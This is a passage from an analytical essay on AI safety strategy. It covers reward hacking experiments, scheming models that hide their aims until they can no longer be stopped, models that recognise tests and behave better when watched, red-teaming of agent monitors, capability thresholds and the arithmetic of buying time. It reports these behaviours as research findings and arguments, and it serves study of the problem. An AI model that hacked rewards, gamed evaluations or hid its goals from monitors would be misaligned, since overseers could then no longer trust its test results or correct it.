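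Experiments already show some of these failures. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models penalised whenever a monitor flagged their behaviour still learned to hack their rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested a system that adds penalties during training as it finds new unwanted patterns. A pattern kept spreading until a penalty explicitly covered it.

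Beigi and colleagues tried closing loopholes partway through training. When they closed two of the three, the model moved to the third, which then accounted for 85–91% of its hacks. Switching to the complete tests cut the hacking rate from 40% to 3%, so an accurate reward did change the behaviour. But the model could still explain how to exploit the flawed tests just as well as before. When the researchers brought those tests back, hacking reached 25% of answers within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

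Penalties can therefore work well as long as they cover what the developers care about. But the model's low rate of hacking under accurate tests was little evidence of how it would behave under inaccurate ones. Above a capability ceiling, developers may have only inaccurate tests.

### Situations too dangerous to test

Developers can test a programming model by giving it programming problems, but they can't give an AI a real opportunity to take over just to see whether it would refuse. Carlsmith considers this the most fundamental difficulty in giving AI systems safe motivations and calls it "generalization without room for mistakes". The system has to learn from safe situations how to behave in dangerous ones, and if it takes over in one of those, nobody can correct the mistake.

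Trained good behaviour may still hold in situations where it could not be tested. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the moon without a practice landing. The AI also needs to behave well only in the situations it actually encounters, not in every conceivable one.

Several things make the problem harder for AI than for a friend. Even in safe situations, developers may be unable to tell whether a system is being honest, so they may unknowingly reward lies. They may recognise bad behaviour and still fail to train it away. For example, some prompts still get today's chatbots to break their rules. The system may also be working against their tests. Developers don't understand its internal workings well enough to predict its behaviour from those alone.

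Some situations are also impossible or too slow to recreate for training, even if they aren't dangerous. A developer might want to know how an AI would act in a world where someone had really cured cancer, but can't create that world. The developer might also want to know how the AI would act on a task that takes many months, but can't run such tasks often enough for training.

As AI systems become more capable, fewer tests are safe to run. A chatbot with modest abilities can talk to thousands of volunteers at little risk, but the same test would be unsafe for a later system so persuasive that any long conversation with it is dangerous. Unless developers' ability to restrict what a system can do keeps pace with its capability, they have to extrapolate further from what they can test.

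Yudkowsky's *Context disaster* compares a weak AI and a much stronger version of it to two different barrels. Draws from one barrel provide statistical guarantees about further draws from the same barrel. If the second barrel is similar, those draws may also be some evidence about what it contains, but they don't provide a guarantee.

Yudkowsky describes two ways that good behaviour could disappear as an AI becomes more capable. In the first, the AI is sincere. An AI that wants to cause smiles makes people happy as long as that is the best way it has to cause them. Once it can manufacture microscopic smiling faces, it does that instead, although its goal has not changed. In the second, the AI is scheming, and behaves well only until its developers can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky compares testing such a system to asking a stranger for five-dollar bills to check whether he is a con man, before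 a deal that would let him steal ten billion dollars. The test fails because a con man would hand over the bills as readily as an honest man would.

Carlsmith points out that developers can test an AI in an enormous number of safe situations at little cost, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests at every stage of training. Psychologists can do nothing like this with people. He also notes that nobody knows which kinds of training flaws lead to which kinds of danger. For example, an AI that learned to cheat on its tasks may still be a long way from wanting to take over the world.

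### The case for sudden failure

Yudkowsky calls the first use of an AI that could kill everyone the "first critical try". Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure on that try. The argument doesn't depend on a jump in capability, because even with steady progress some system will be the first that could succeed at takeover.

He adds that many problems will appear only in highly capable systems, or will come back after developers seem to have fixed them. One example is an AI deliberately deceiving its programmers. If deception appears about as early as the typical problem, about half of the problems of superintelligence will show up only after systems have begun to deceive. That fraction is a guess, but it explains why he doesn't expect developers to find the problems one by one in a convenient order.

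In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares expects a jump in which AI systems become very good in areas far from their training, but their good behaviour does not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and his main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough. When humans became intelligent enough to understand what they had been selected for, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

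Soares also has an argument that doesn't rely on evolution. Systems can learn the same lessons about accurate reasoning from many different tasks, because it is useful for almost any goal. Training therefore pulls them towards general competence. He sees no similar pull towards the goals that developers want, since a highly competent system can pursue almost anything. Competence may even work against earlier training, because a system that has learned to allow its own shutdown may realise that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goals.

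He expects alignment tests to go well until the turn and give false comfort. He admits that this makes his view hard to test in advance. He thinks most of the evidence that could warn sceptics is already available, so they may remain unconvinced until it is too late. A better scientific understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or seeing systems cross certain thresholds of capability without a turn, but he can't say exactly which thresholds.

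### The case for gradual failure

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between AI training and human evolution. Animals learn a lot during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and evolution passes on only slow changes in inherited traits. On his account, human abilities rose sharply when culture let each generation keep what the last had learned. He sees no such bottleneck in AI training, and so no reason to expect a similar leap.

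*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* says part of this account is misleading about evolutionary history. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls it "quite a leap" to go from explaining one development in human history to disregarding evolution as evidence altogether. By that standard, people would have to discard most historical analogies. Even if Pope is right about humans, he has removed only one reason to expect a sudden turn. He has not shown that there won't be one, and his argument does not refute Soares's argument about competence.

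Pope also compared a list of alignment techniques with a list of plausible capability advances, and expected no pair to conflict catastrophically. A commenter replied that the advances on his list were small and the techniques weak, and that harder alignment problems would need stronger techniques, which might break more easily when the systems changed. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be and how much people will supervise them. That seems right, since people who keep correcting a system's behaviour as it learns have more chances to catch a change in its goals.

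The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a more practical case in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the book's main story, an AI becomes dangerous after a 16-hour run on 200,000 processors. Barak doesn't believe an alignment technique that worked before such a run would fail completely after it. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more. Developers would have to generalise only from the problems they had already met to the next one, never from a jailbroken chatbot straight to a takeover. If their methods were failing, the harm would grow from model to model, and people would see it long before anything like extinction.

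Barak is no optimist about existing methods. He said in the same discussion that they will not scale and that developers need new ones.

One commenter replied that many techniques for improving AI reportedly work at small scale but fail at large scale, though the commenter wasn't sure anyone had studied this well. Reward hacking, where a little optimisation often helps but more does harm, is a better-documented example. Barak agreed that things can change with scale and that developers have to keep measuring. But he distinguished between training a much larger model from scratch, where he also expected surprises, and giving an existing model a little extra training, as in the book. He expected people to be able to observe any deterioration in either case.

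### What gradual progress implies

The experiments partly support both sides. In Beigi and colleagues' study, the share of programs that really worked fell from 49% to 12% within a single training run, so a reward can stop working that quickly, at least when researchers have planted loopholes in it. But there were signs beforehand. When asked about hacked solutions, the model could explain both why they were wrong and why the tests would accept them, and this ability became common about 40 steps before hacking did. Some versions of the model that scored high on these questions but hacked less than 5% of the time were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. A developer who measured only the hacking would have missed this warning.

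A gradual change in ability can also cause a sudden change in behaviour. In the invented example of the hard task, suppose the chance of detecting cheating falls slowly from 30% to 20% as models improve. A system that only maximises its reward would switch from never cheating to always cheating when the chance drops below 25%. Real models are less consistent, but the larger agents in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation switched strategies in much the same way.

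The same behaviour can do much more harm in a more capable model. Christiano sees no interesting difference between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government, because the second is the same behaviour in a smarter system. If so, Barak is right that smaller incidents will come first, but Yudkowsky could also be right that the first successful takeover allows no second try. Another commenter argued that current methods make failures less frequent without limiting how bad each one can be. In that case, a long record of small failures would not limit the harm the next one could do.

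Barak's expectation of visible warnings is weakest for systems that hide their aims. One commenter asked him to imagine that every scheming AI above some capability level X can reliably avoid detection, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study schemers only below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. Capability could rise from X to Y as smoothly as Barak expects without any visible failures. The schemers that researchers caught might also be a poor guide to the rest, since they would be the ones that were bad at hiding.

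To leave a takeover to its successor, a model would have to be patient and care about more than its own success. Barak doubts that a model would develop covert aims, show no sign of them, and leave the takeover to a later generation. He thinks a tendency to act covertly would change gradually between generations, and that researchers would see it. He agrees that scheming and collusion between models are among the hardest things to study, but expects work on current models to teach something useful, even if the lesson is that the problem is getting worse and nobody has a good solution. He also accepts that developers might watch the failures grow and not deal with them.

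## Noticing in time that a method has stopped working

A developer that relies on a limited method has to stop, or switch to a better one, before its systems pass the ceiling. To do that, it needs to estimate where the ceiling is and measure how capable its current systems are. It also needs to keep a margin between the two and check often enough that capability can't cross the whole margin between checks.

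Scuba divers manage their air in much the same way. A diver knows roughly how much air the ascent will take, reads the gauge, and turns back with some to spare in case the gauge is wrong. Air runs down faster at greater depth, so the diver checks the gauge more often.

### Margins and check intervals

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring AI capability by time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task typically takes a human. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months.

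Progress has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. The table shows how much capability grows between checks at the historical and latest rates.

| Time between checks | Growth at the historical rate (210 days) | Growth at the latest rate (3.6 months) |
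|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

Suppose a method's ceiling is at twice the capability of a developer's current systems. At the latest rate of progress, the developer's systems would reach that ceiling in 3.6 months. Checking every three months would be just often enough, but a developer that checks every six months could overshoot the ceiling by 60% before its next check. At the historical rate, checking every six months would have been enough.

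The margin also has to cover the time a developer takes to run the tests, interpret the results and act on them. If it checks every three months and takes two months to respond, capability can grow for five months, or 2.6-fold, before anything changes. A wider margin allows more time, but the developer has to give up using systems that it could have handled safely. Each doubling of the margin also adds only another 3.6 months, and less if progress keeps speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures.

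### What task length leaves out

The length of the tasks a model can complete is only a rough proxy for what makes a safety method fail. A monitor fails when a system can hide what it is doing, and a reward fails when a system finds a loophole in it. A model might complete tasks twice as long because it makes fewer careless mistakes, without getting better at hiding what it does.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Developers should be wary of using the speed of progress on short tasks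 to estimate how long a margin on long tasks will last.

The horizons themselves may also be wrong. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people whose completion times set the task lengths were all faster or all slower than typical, by about as much as people normally differ, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than a twofold margin would cover.

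Part of this error may cancel out. If a developer measures both the ceiling and its current systems on the same tasks, and the error is the same at every task length, the ratio between them stays correct. The ratio would be wrong if the people who timed the hardest tasks were more skilled than those who timed the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, so a model with a 27-hour horizon completes some much longer tasks, though less often. If a single success at escaping control would be a disaster, the developer should care about what its model can do one time in a hundred, which could include tasks well beyond the published horizon.

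Some critics think that horizons instead overstate how well AI does real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data about real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from another index of benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The horizon for real work at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

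If Naam is right, AI systems may be further from some ceilings than their benchmark results suggest, and developers could check less often. This applies most to harms that require long stretches of messy work, such as running a covert operation for months. Slipping a single flaw past a code reviewer is closer to the short, tidy tasks that benchmarks measure well.

### When the tests run out

By early 2026 the leading models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, which made their time horizons hard to estimate precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the latest rate of doubling, that interval covers 13 months of progress. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had estimated rather than measured how long many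 of those take humans.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the most that METR could measure without new tasks. This is only a lower limit, and a developer needs an upper limit to know that its safety method still works. If the method fails for models that can work for 40 hours, a finding of at least 16 doesn't show that the model is below 40.

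METR has since added harder tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. In January 2026 Cotra guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too low. The 27-hour figure, from November, is close to her original guess, but it comes from different tasks, so the two are not directly comparable. A developer tracking its own margin has the same problem each time it replaces its tests.

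Replacing them also takes longer as models improve, because timing a person on a two-week task takes two weeks per attempt. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon will reach a full working month, about 160 hours, in roughly nine months.

METR (2026) proposes an alternative called the expenditure horizon. Evaluators give an AI agent a problem that people have already worked hard to optimise, and measure how its score improves as they spend more on running it. They compare this with what further spending on human labour would achieve. Because the agent gets a continuous score instead of a pass or a fail, evaluators need fewer attempts to tell two models apart. The score can also keep improving until the problem has no improvements left to find.

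### Jumps between releases

Even a perfect measurement of today's model may not predict how capable the next one will be. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months later. Taken at face value, the estimates for the two models imply that the horizon grew 2.4-fold, compared with the 1.6-fold growth expected from a steady doubling every 3.6 months. A developer could have tested Opus 4.5 the day before Opus 4.6 came out, found its horizon at half the safety method's ceiling, and still have exceeded that ceiling with the new model.

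Anthropic tracks its models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its leading models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year when Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend, which amounts to five extra months of progress in one release. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was back near the earlier trend. Checks run on a fixed schedule would catch a jump like this in time only by luck, so a developer has to test each new model before anyone, including its own staff, relies on it.

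Outsiders see these jumps late. Kinniment and colleagues measured only public models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment pointing out that companies have more powerful models they have not released. If a company's internal models are two months ahead of its public ones, a twofold margin above the public models is only about a 1.4-fold margin above the internal ones.

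### Models that recognise tests

These measurements all assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability, which would lead developers to underestimate how close it is to a ceiling. It could also behave unusually well, which would make a safety method look more effective than it is.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR tested whether the model was hiding abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system's review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident in the results. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

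Models now often recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated conversations designed to test its behaviour. In 43% of them, the company found signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected a choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

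A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort measurements in either direction. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers, which would make it look more capable than it is.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious, tempting shortcut, both with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, while cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. A developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the line would underestimate how often it cheats without the line by a factor of nearly five.

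Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a larger set of such traps. But it did exploit flaws that happened to be in an ordinary programming task. peralice suspects that the model improved mainly at avoiding recognisable traps. The work took only a couple of days, though, and the results are tentative.

By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose worsened them. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

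The two results may be compatible, because the line that peralice added announced a test and also said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hints at its purpose. If they are, the important question is whether a model knows what the testers want to see. More capable models will presumably guess this correctly more often, so the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found, which currently makes models look worse than they are, could shrink and eventually reverse.

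### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers have begun to publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. In effect, the threshold is the developer's estimate of the ceiling of its existing safeguards.

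These frameworks are a form of if-then commitment, in which a company or government promises to act if AI reaches a certain capability. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies signed frontier safety commitments. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, notes that people with very different expectations about AI can support this approach, because the promised action is required only if a system reaches the threshold. But it also thinks capability evaluations are not on track to fill the role these commitments give them.

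Greenblatt reached a similar view after reading the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, in which Anthropic described its tests of the model. One threshold concerned whether the model could automate AI research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of its staff. Anthropic would judge the model to be below the threshold if most of them thought it could not do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made their work less than three times as fast. Greenblatt objected that if even a quarter of them thought the model could do the job, that would be a lot of evidence that it might be above the threshold.

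He still agreed with Anthropic that the model was probably below its thresholds. But he based this on assuming it was not a big step up from earlier models, on METR's time horizons, and on guesses about tests that Anthropic had not fully described. With the system card alone, he would have been much less sure. He concluded that capability evaluations now provide little assurance, partly because Anthropic should do better and partly because nobody has solved the problem. The jump to Claude Mythos Preview shows the risk of assuming continuity for every new model.

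Even after months of study, it can be hard to say whether a company has crossed a threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

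Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a post about the assessment, quoted by Mowshowitz, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own framework. Two weeks after the assessment, Naam wrote that Anthropic expected to soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. An estimate of between 1.3 and 3 is too wide to show whether the pace has doubled. Outsiders can't determine this either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could also be plausibly interpreted in several ways.

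Some of the company's published figures relate more directly to what a threshold covers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would have grown about threefold in those six months, so a developer that used them to set its check intervals could have missed most of this change. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

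Developers can also test the safety method itself. METR has looked for ways to get past the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents, a practice called red-teaming. If monitors catch a smaller share of these attempts each time developers upgrade their agents, the agents are getting closer to the ceiling, regardless of how time horizons have changed. The test depends on the red team's skill, though, and a good result may mean only that the team missed a trick that a stronger model would find.

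### Compute and loss as limits

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives strong reasons in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) to think that training compute is a poor guide to capability, though it would be much easier to set limits on. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Better algorithms have produced most of the growth in capability in recent years, and public estimates of the models' training compute have usually been too high.

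Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every six months. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, it will take a quarter of that in a year. A government that set its limit at 10^26 would then miss the models it meant to catch.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, sees this as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to build dangerous systems. A commenter replied that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models and that the largest may have used more. Compute also still matters for the speed of progress. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so monitoring it can show who is able to advance quickly, even if it can't show how capable a particular model is.

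Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model has learned to predict text before developers train it further to solve problems and act as an assistant. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

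Pachocki's proposal usefully ties permission to advance directly to progress on safety methods. But reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, so a limit on loss alone would miss those gains. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss.

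### What a warning is worth

A developer that notices a failure may still not know how to fix it. AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face in 2026, and METR later investigated. Christiano sees this kind of hacking and a takeover attempt as the same behaviour at different levels of capability, and he wouldn't bet on visible failures giving developers many ideas for a fix.

Warnings may also become harder to interpret. Christiano worries that people will depend on AI assistants to identify threats and won't be able to tell real threats from false alarms. A developer would then miss some real failures if it ignored its assistants, and would repeatedly halt work unnecessarily if it always believed them.

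His doubt is most convincing for failures that researchers understand but can't prevent. Other failures do suggest what to change. Hsu and Arnesen found that their models did worse in tests than in use, and traced part of the difference to wrong guesses about what each test was for. OpenAI now tracks the gap. When Beigi and colleagues replaced their flawed tests with accurate ones, hacking fell sharply. In both cases, the researchers could easily repeat the failure and change one thing at a time, which they could not do with an attempted takeover.

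The better argument for warnings is that they change what people are willing to do. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to expect faster progress, though he thought the evidence was already clear. He also supports calls for Congress to subpoena the company. Anthropic's chief executive has called for developers to slow frontier progress together. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the kind of loss data that Kaplan notes companies rarely share. These steps are modest compared with halting a training run, but they make coordinated restraint easier, which can keep a developer below a ceiling even when nobody knows how to raise it.

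The effect of a warning depends on what people have agreed beforehand. Without an agreement, a developer under commercial pressure can treat an incident as a fault in one product, patch it and carry on. An if-then commitment makes that harder, because the developer said what it would do before it knew which of its models the promise would affect. The warning also has to come early enough. If a government needs six months to respond and capability keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it needs the warning while the ceiling is still more than three times current capability.

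## What the time gained by a limited method is worth

A limited method can still be valuable if people use the time before it fails to prepare for the failure. Raising the method's capability ceiling or slowing the advance of frontier AI capabilities would extend that time.

A town beside a rising river has a similar choice. It can build its flood wall higher or try to get less water released from a dam upstream. Either would give residents more time to move to higher ground. The town can raise the wall on its own, but to reduce the flow it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the dam.

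### The arithmetic of gaining time

If capability doubles every D months, raising a ceiling by a factor of k gains:

time gained = D × log₂ k

Raising a method's capability ceiling tenfold covers about 3.3 doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that gains about 12 months. This is about half the 23 or so months it would have gained at a doubling time of seven months, roughly the historical rate.

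Slowing the frontier stretches all the time that remains before it reaches the ceiling. The table shows how the two approaches combine.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of current capability | Time to reach it at the latest rate | Time to reach it at half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 48 months |

If a safety method works up to ten times current capability, a developer could gain 12 months by raising that ceiling another tenfold, or by halving the rate of progress. Doing both gains 36 months, because reaching the higher ceiling takes twice as long when capability grows half as fast. In this simple model, better safety methods and slower progress each make the other more valuable.

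These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure a ceiling well enough to say that a new technique has raised it tenfold. Raising a ceiling gains no time if another necessary method fails first. If a developer relies on both a monitor and secure computers, and the monitor has the lower ceiling, making the computers more secure won't postpone the failure. Slower progress at the frontier gives every method more time, including unfinished methods that are meant to scale.

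The two approaches also differ in which AI systems people have during the extra months. Raising the ceiling gives them more capable systems, which could contribute more to safety research but could do more damage if another defence failed. Slowing the frontier leaves them with weaker systems and a longer wait for the benefits of stronger ones.

### What people could do with the time

How much time is enough depends on what people want to do with it. In a 2026 essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, considers several uses. The most obvious is alignment research. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so a hard version of the alignment problem could take them a very long time to solve on their own. He therefore wants AI systems to do much of the work, which requires any slowdown to leave researchers enough computing power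 and access to capable models.

Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to make some humans more intelligent, because they doubt that even today's best researchers could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it involves changing biological brains. Researchers would have to develop the techniques, produce the enhanced people and then wait for them to do alignment research at the speed of biological thought. Detailed software copies of human brains could work much faster, but he thinks the technology is still far off. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on developing it.

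People could also prepare for AI's other effects on society, or strengthen the restraint to make it last longer. But a method that gains 12 months doesn't provide enough time for a ten-year project unless something else provides the other nine years. Most limited methods are therefore useful mainly for research that people can finish quickly.

Christiano thinks that if existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, even a very successful effort to buy time would probably gain months or years, not decades. He considers a four-year delay less likely than not, even if people had dramatic evidence of severe risk.

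He also expects those months or years to be chaotic. Human attention and coordination would be scarce, and immediate threats would take up much of both. AI would speed up everything somewhat but wouldn't be good enough to replace human labour. Its strategic advice and conceptual research might still be "slop", meaning work that looks sound on a quick review but isn't. People would then have more to check and would find it harder to take on ambitious projects that they hadn't already broken down into routine steps.

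Better AI would solve only part of this. Christiano points out that even very competent systems would have trouble dividing a research project among many copies and finishing it quickly, because some steps have to wait for others. People might also take too long to understand an AI's solution in an unfamiliar field well enough to trust and use it.

Christiano pictures this world in detail and does not conclude that the people in it will definitely find a solution. He thinks AI help and extra time could both make a big difference, but not enough to make today's preparation irrelevant. If existing methods are going to break down, researchers could do much of the thinking about their replacements now.

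One objection is that research done now might not apply to the systems that eventually matter. Christiano replies that in 2016 he described what he thought transformative AI would look like, and he thinks that description fits AI in 2026 well. He suspects that AI will change less between today's systems and broadly superhuman ones than it has in the last ten years. One forecast is limited evidence, especially when the forecaster judges it himself, but it shows that useful preparation ten years ahead was possible at least once.

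### When to spend a limited amount of restraint

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues that if people can restrain AI development only for a limited time, they should do so in the "sweet spot", when AI could greatly help safety work but could not yet take over. If they pause earlier, the work depends mostly on human researchers, and if they pause later, they have to work with systems that could disempower humanity.

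Limited methods can widen the sweet spot. Whether an AI could take over depends partly on the defences around it, so better monitoring or computer security raises the capability at which takeover becomes possible. If the sweet spot covers a fourfold range of capability, the frontier would cross it in about seven months at the latest rate of progress. Defences that doubled its upper limit would add another 3.6 months, which is about the best time for a limited method to gain because AI systems would be capable enough to help throughout.

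However, Carlsmith accepts that there may be no sweet spot, because AI might become able to take over before it can greatly improve safety work, or at the same time. The sweet spot might also be so narrow that frontier systems pass through it before anyone benefits, or developers might fail to get useful safety work out of systems capable of it. Pausing there would also be dangerous, because the systems would be close to being able to take over and would probably be good enough at AI research to advance the frontier quickly if a developer let them.

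Carlsmith also questions his own assumption that the supply of restraint is fixed. Early restraint could make later restraint easier by establishing monitoring, giving people practice at coordinating and changing which policies seem realistic. He thinks it is reasonable to distrust anyone who races ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment, because racing builds momentum. He concludes that there is no decisive argument for saving all restraint for the sweet spot.

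An invented example shows how much the practice could matter. Suppose a government can hold development back for 12 months in total, and AI makes safety research three times as fast in the sweet spot. Saving all 12 months for the sweet spot would produce 36 months' worth of research, but if the government has only a 40% chance of following through, the expected amount is 14.4 months' worth. Now suppose it holds development back for three months now, at the normal speed of research, and saves nine for later. If the practice raises the chance of following through to 50%, the expected total is 16.5 months' worth. The early pause produces more expected research than saving all 12 months if it raises that chance above about 42%.

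The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has also argued for slowing down late. In 2023 he described a plan for a company in a very bad position. If it doesn't use its most powerful AI, another developer's AI may cause a catastrophe, but if it uses that AI as fully as possible, the AI may take over. The company would rely on fairly simple methods, such as using AI to help people check AI outputs and creating situations in which a system wrongly believes it could do something catastrophic.

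Shlegeris later regretted how calmly he had presented this. If companies followed such a plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, he put the chance of takeover at about 10-20%, which he called totally unacceptable. He thought that with better coordination, people might reasonably aim for around 1%. One way to get there was to go slower at the end, because he thought much of the danger comes from giving powerful systems important work before anyone has had time to understand them. He would feel substantially safer if companies spent a decade automating research and development instead of causing explosive economic growth within a year.

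Christiano expects the time gained to be far less than a decade. But the first few years may bring much of the benefit, since researchers would presumably start with the easiest problems.

### How much delay is worth its cost

Safe superintelligence might prevent many deaths from disease and old age and protect civilisation from dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Even a perfectly run slowdown would leave people exposed to those risks for longer.

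In his 2026 essay, Carlsmith discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only the interests of people alive today. In this model, how fast the risk from AI falls matters more than how high it starts. Even if the chance of dying from superintelligence starts at 99%, waiting another year makes sense only if it lowers that chance by more than the ordinary risk of dying that year. Bostrom generally finds that this justifies waiting at most a few years after developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

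Carlsmith puts the average annual risk of death at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom uses 2.5%, which assumes people have 40 years left on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and that leaving out future generations is a serious moral omission. He assumes that civilisation as a whole faces a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, which he thinks is quite achievable for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

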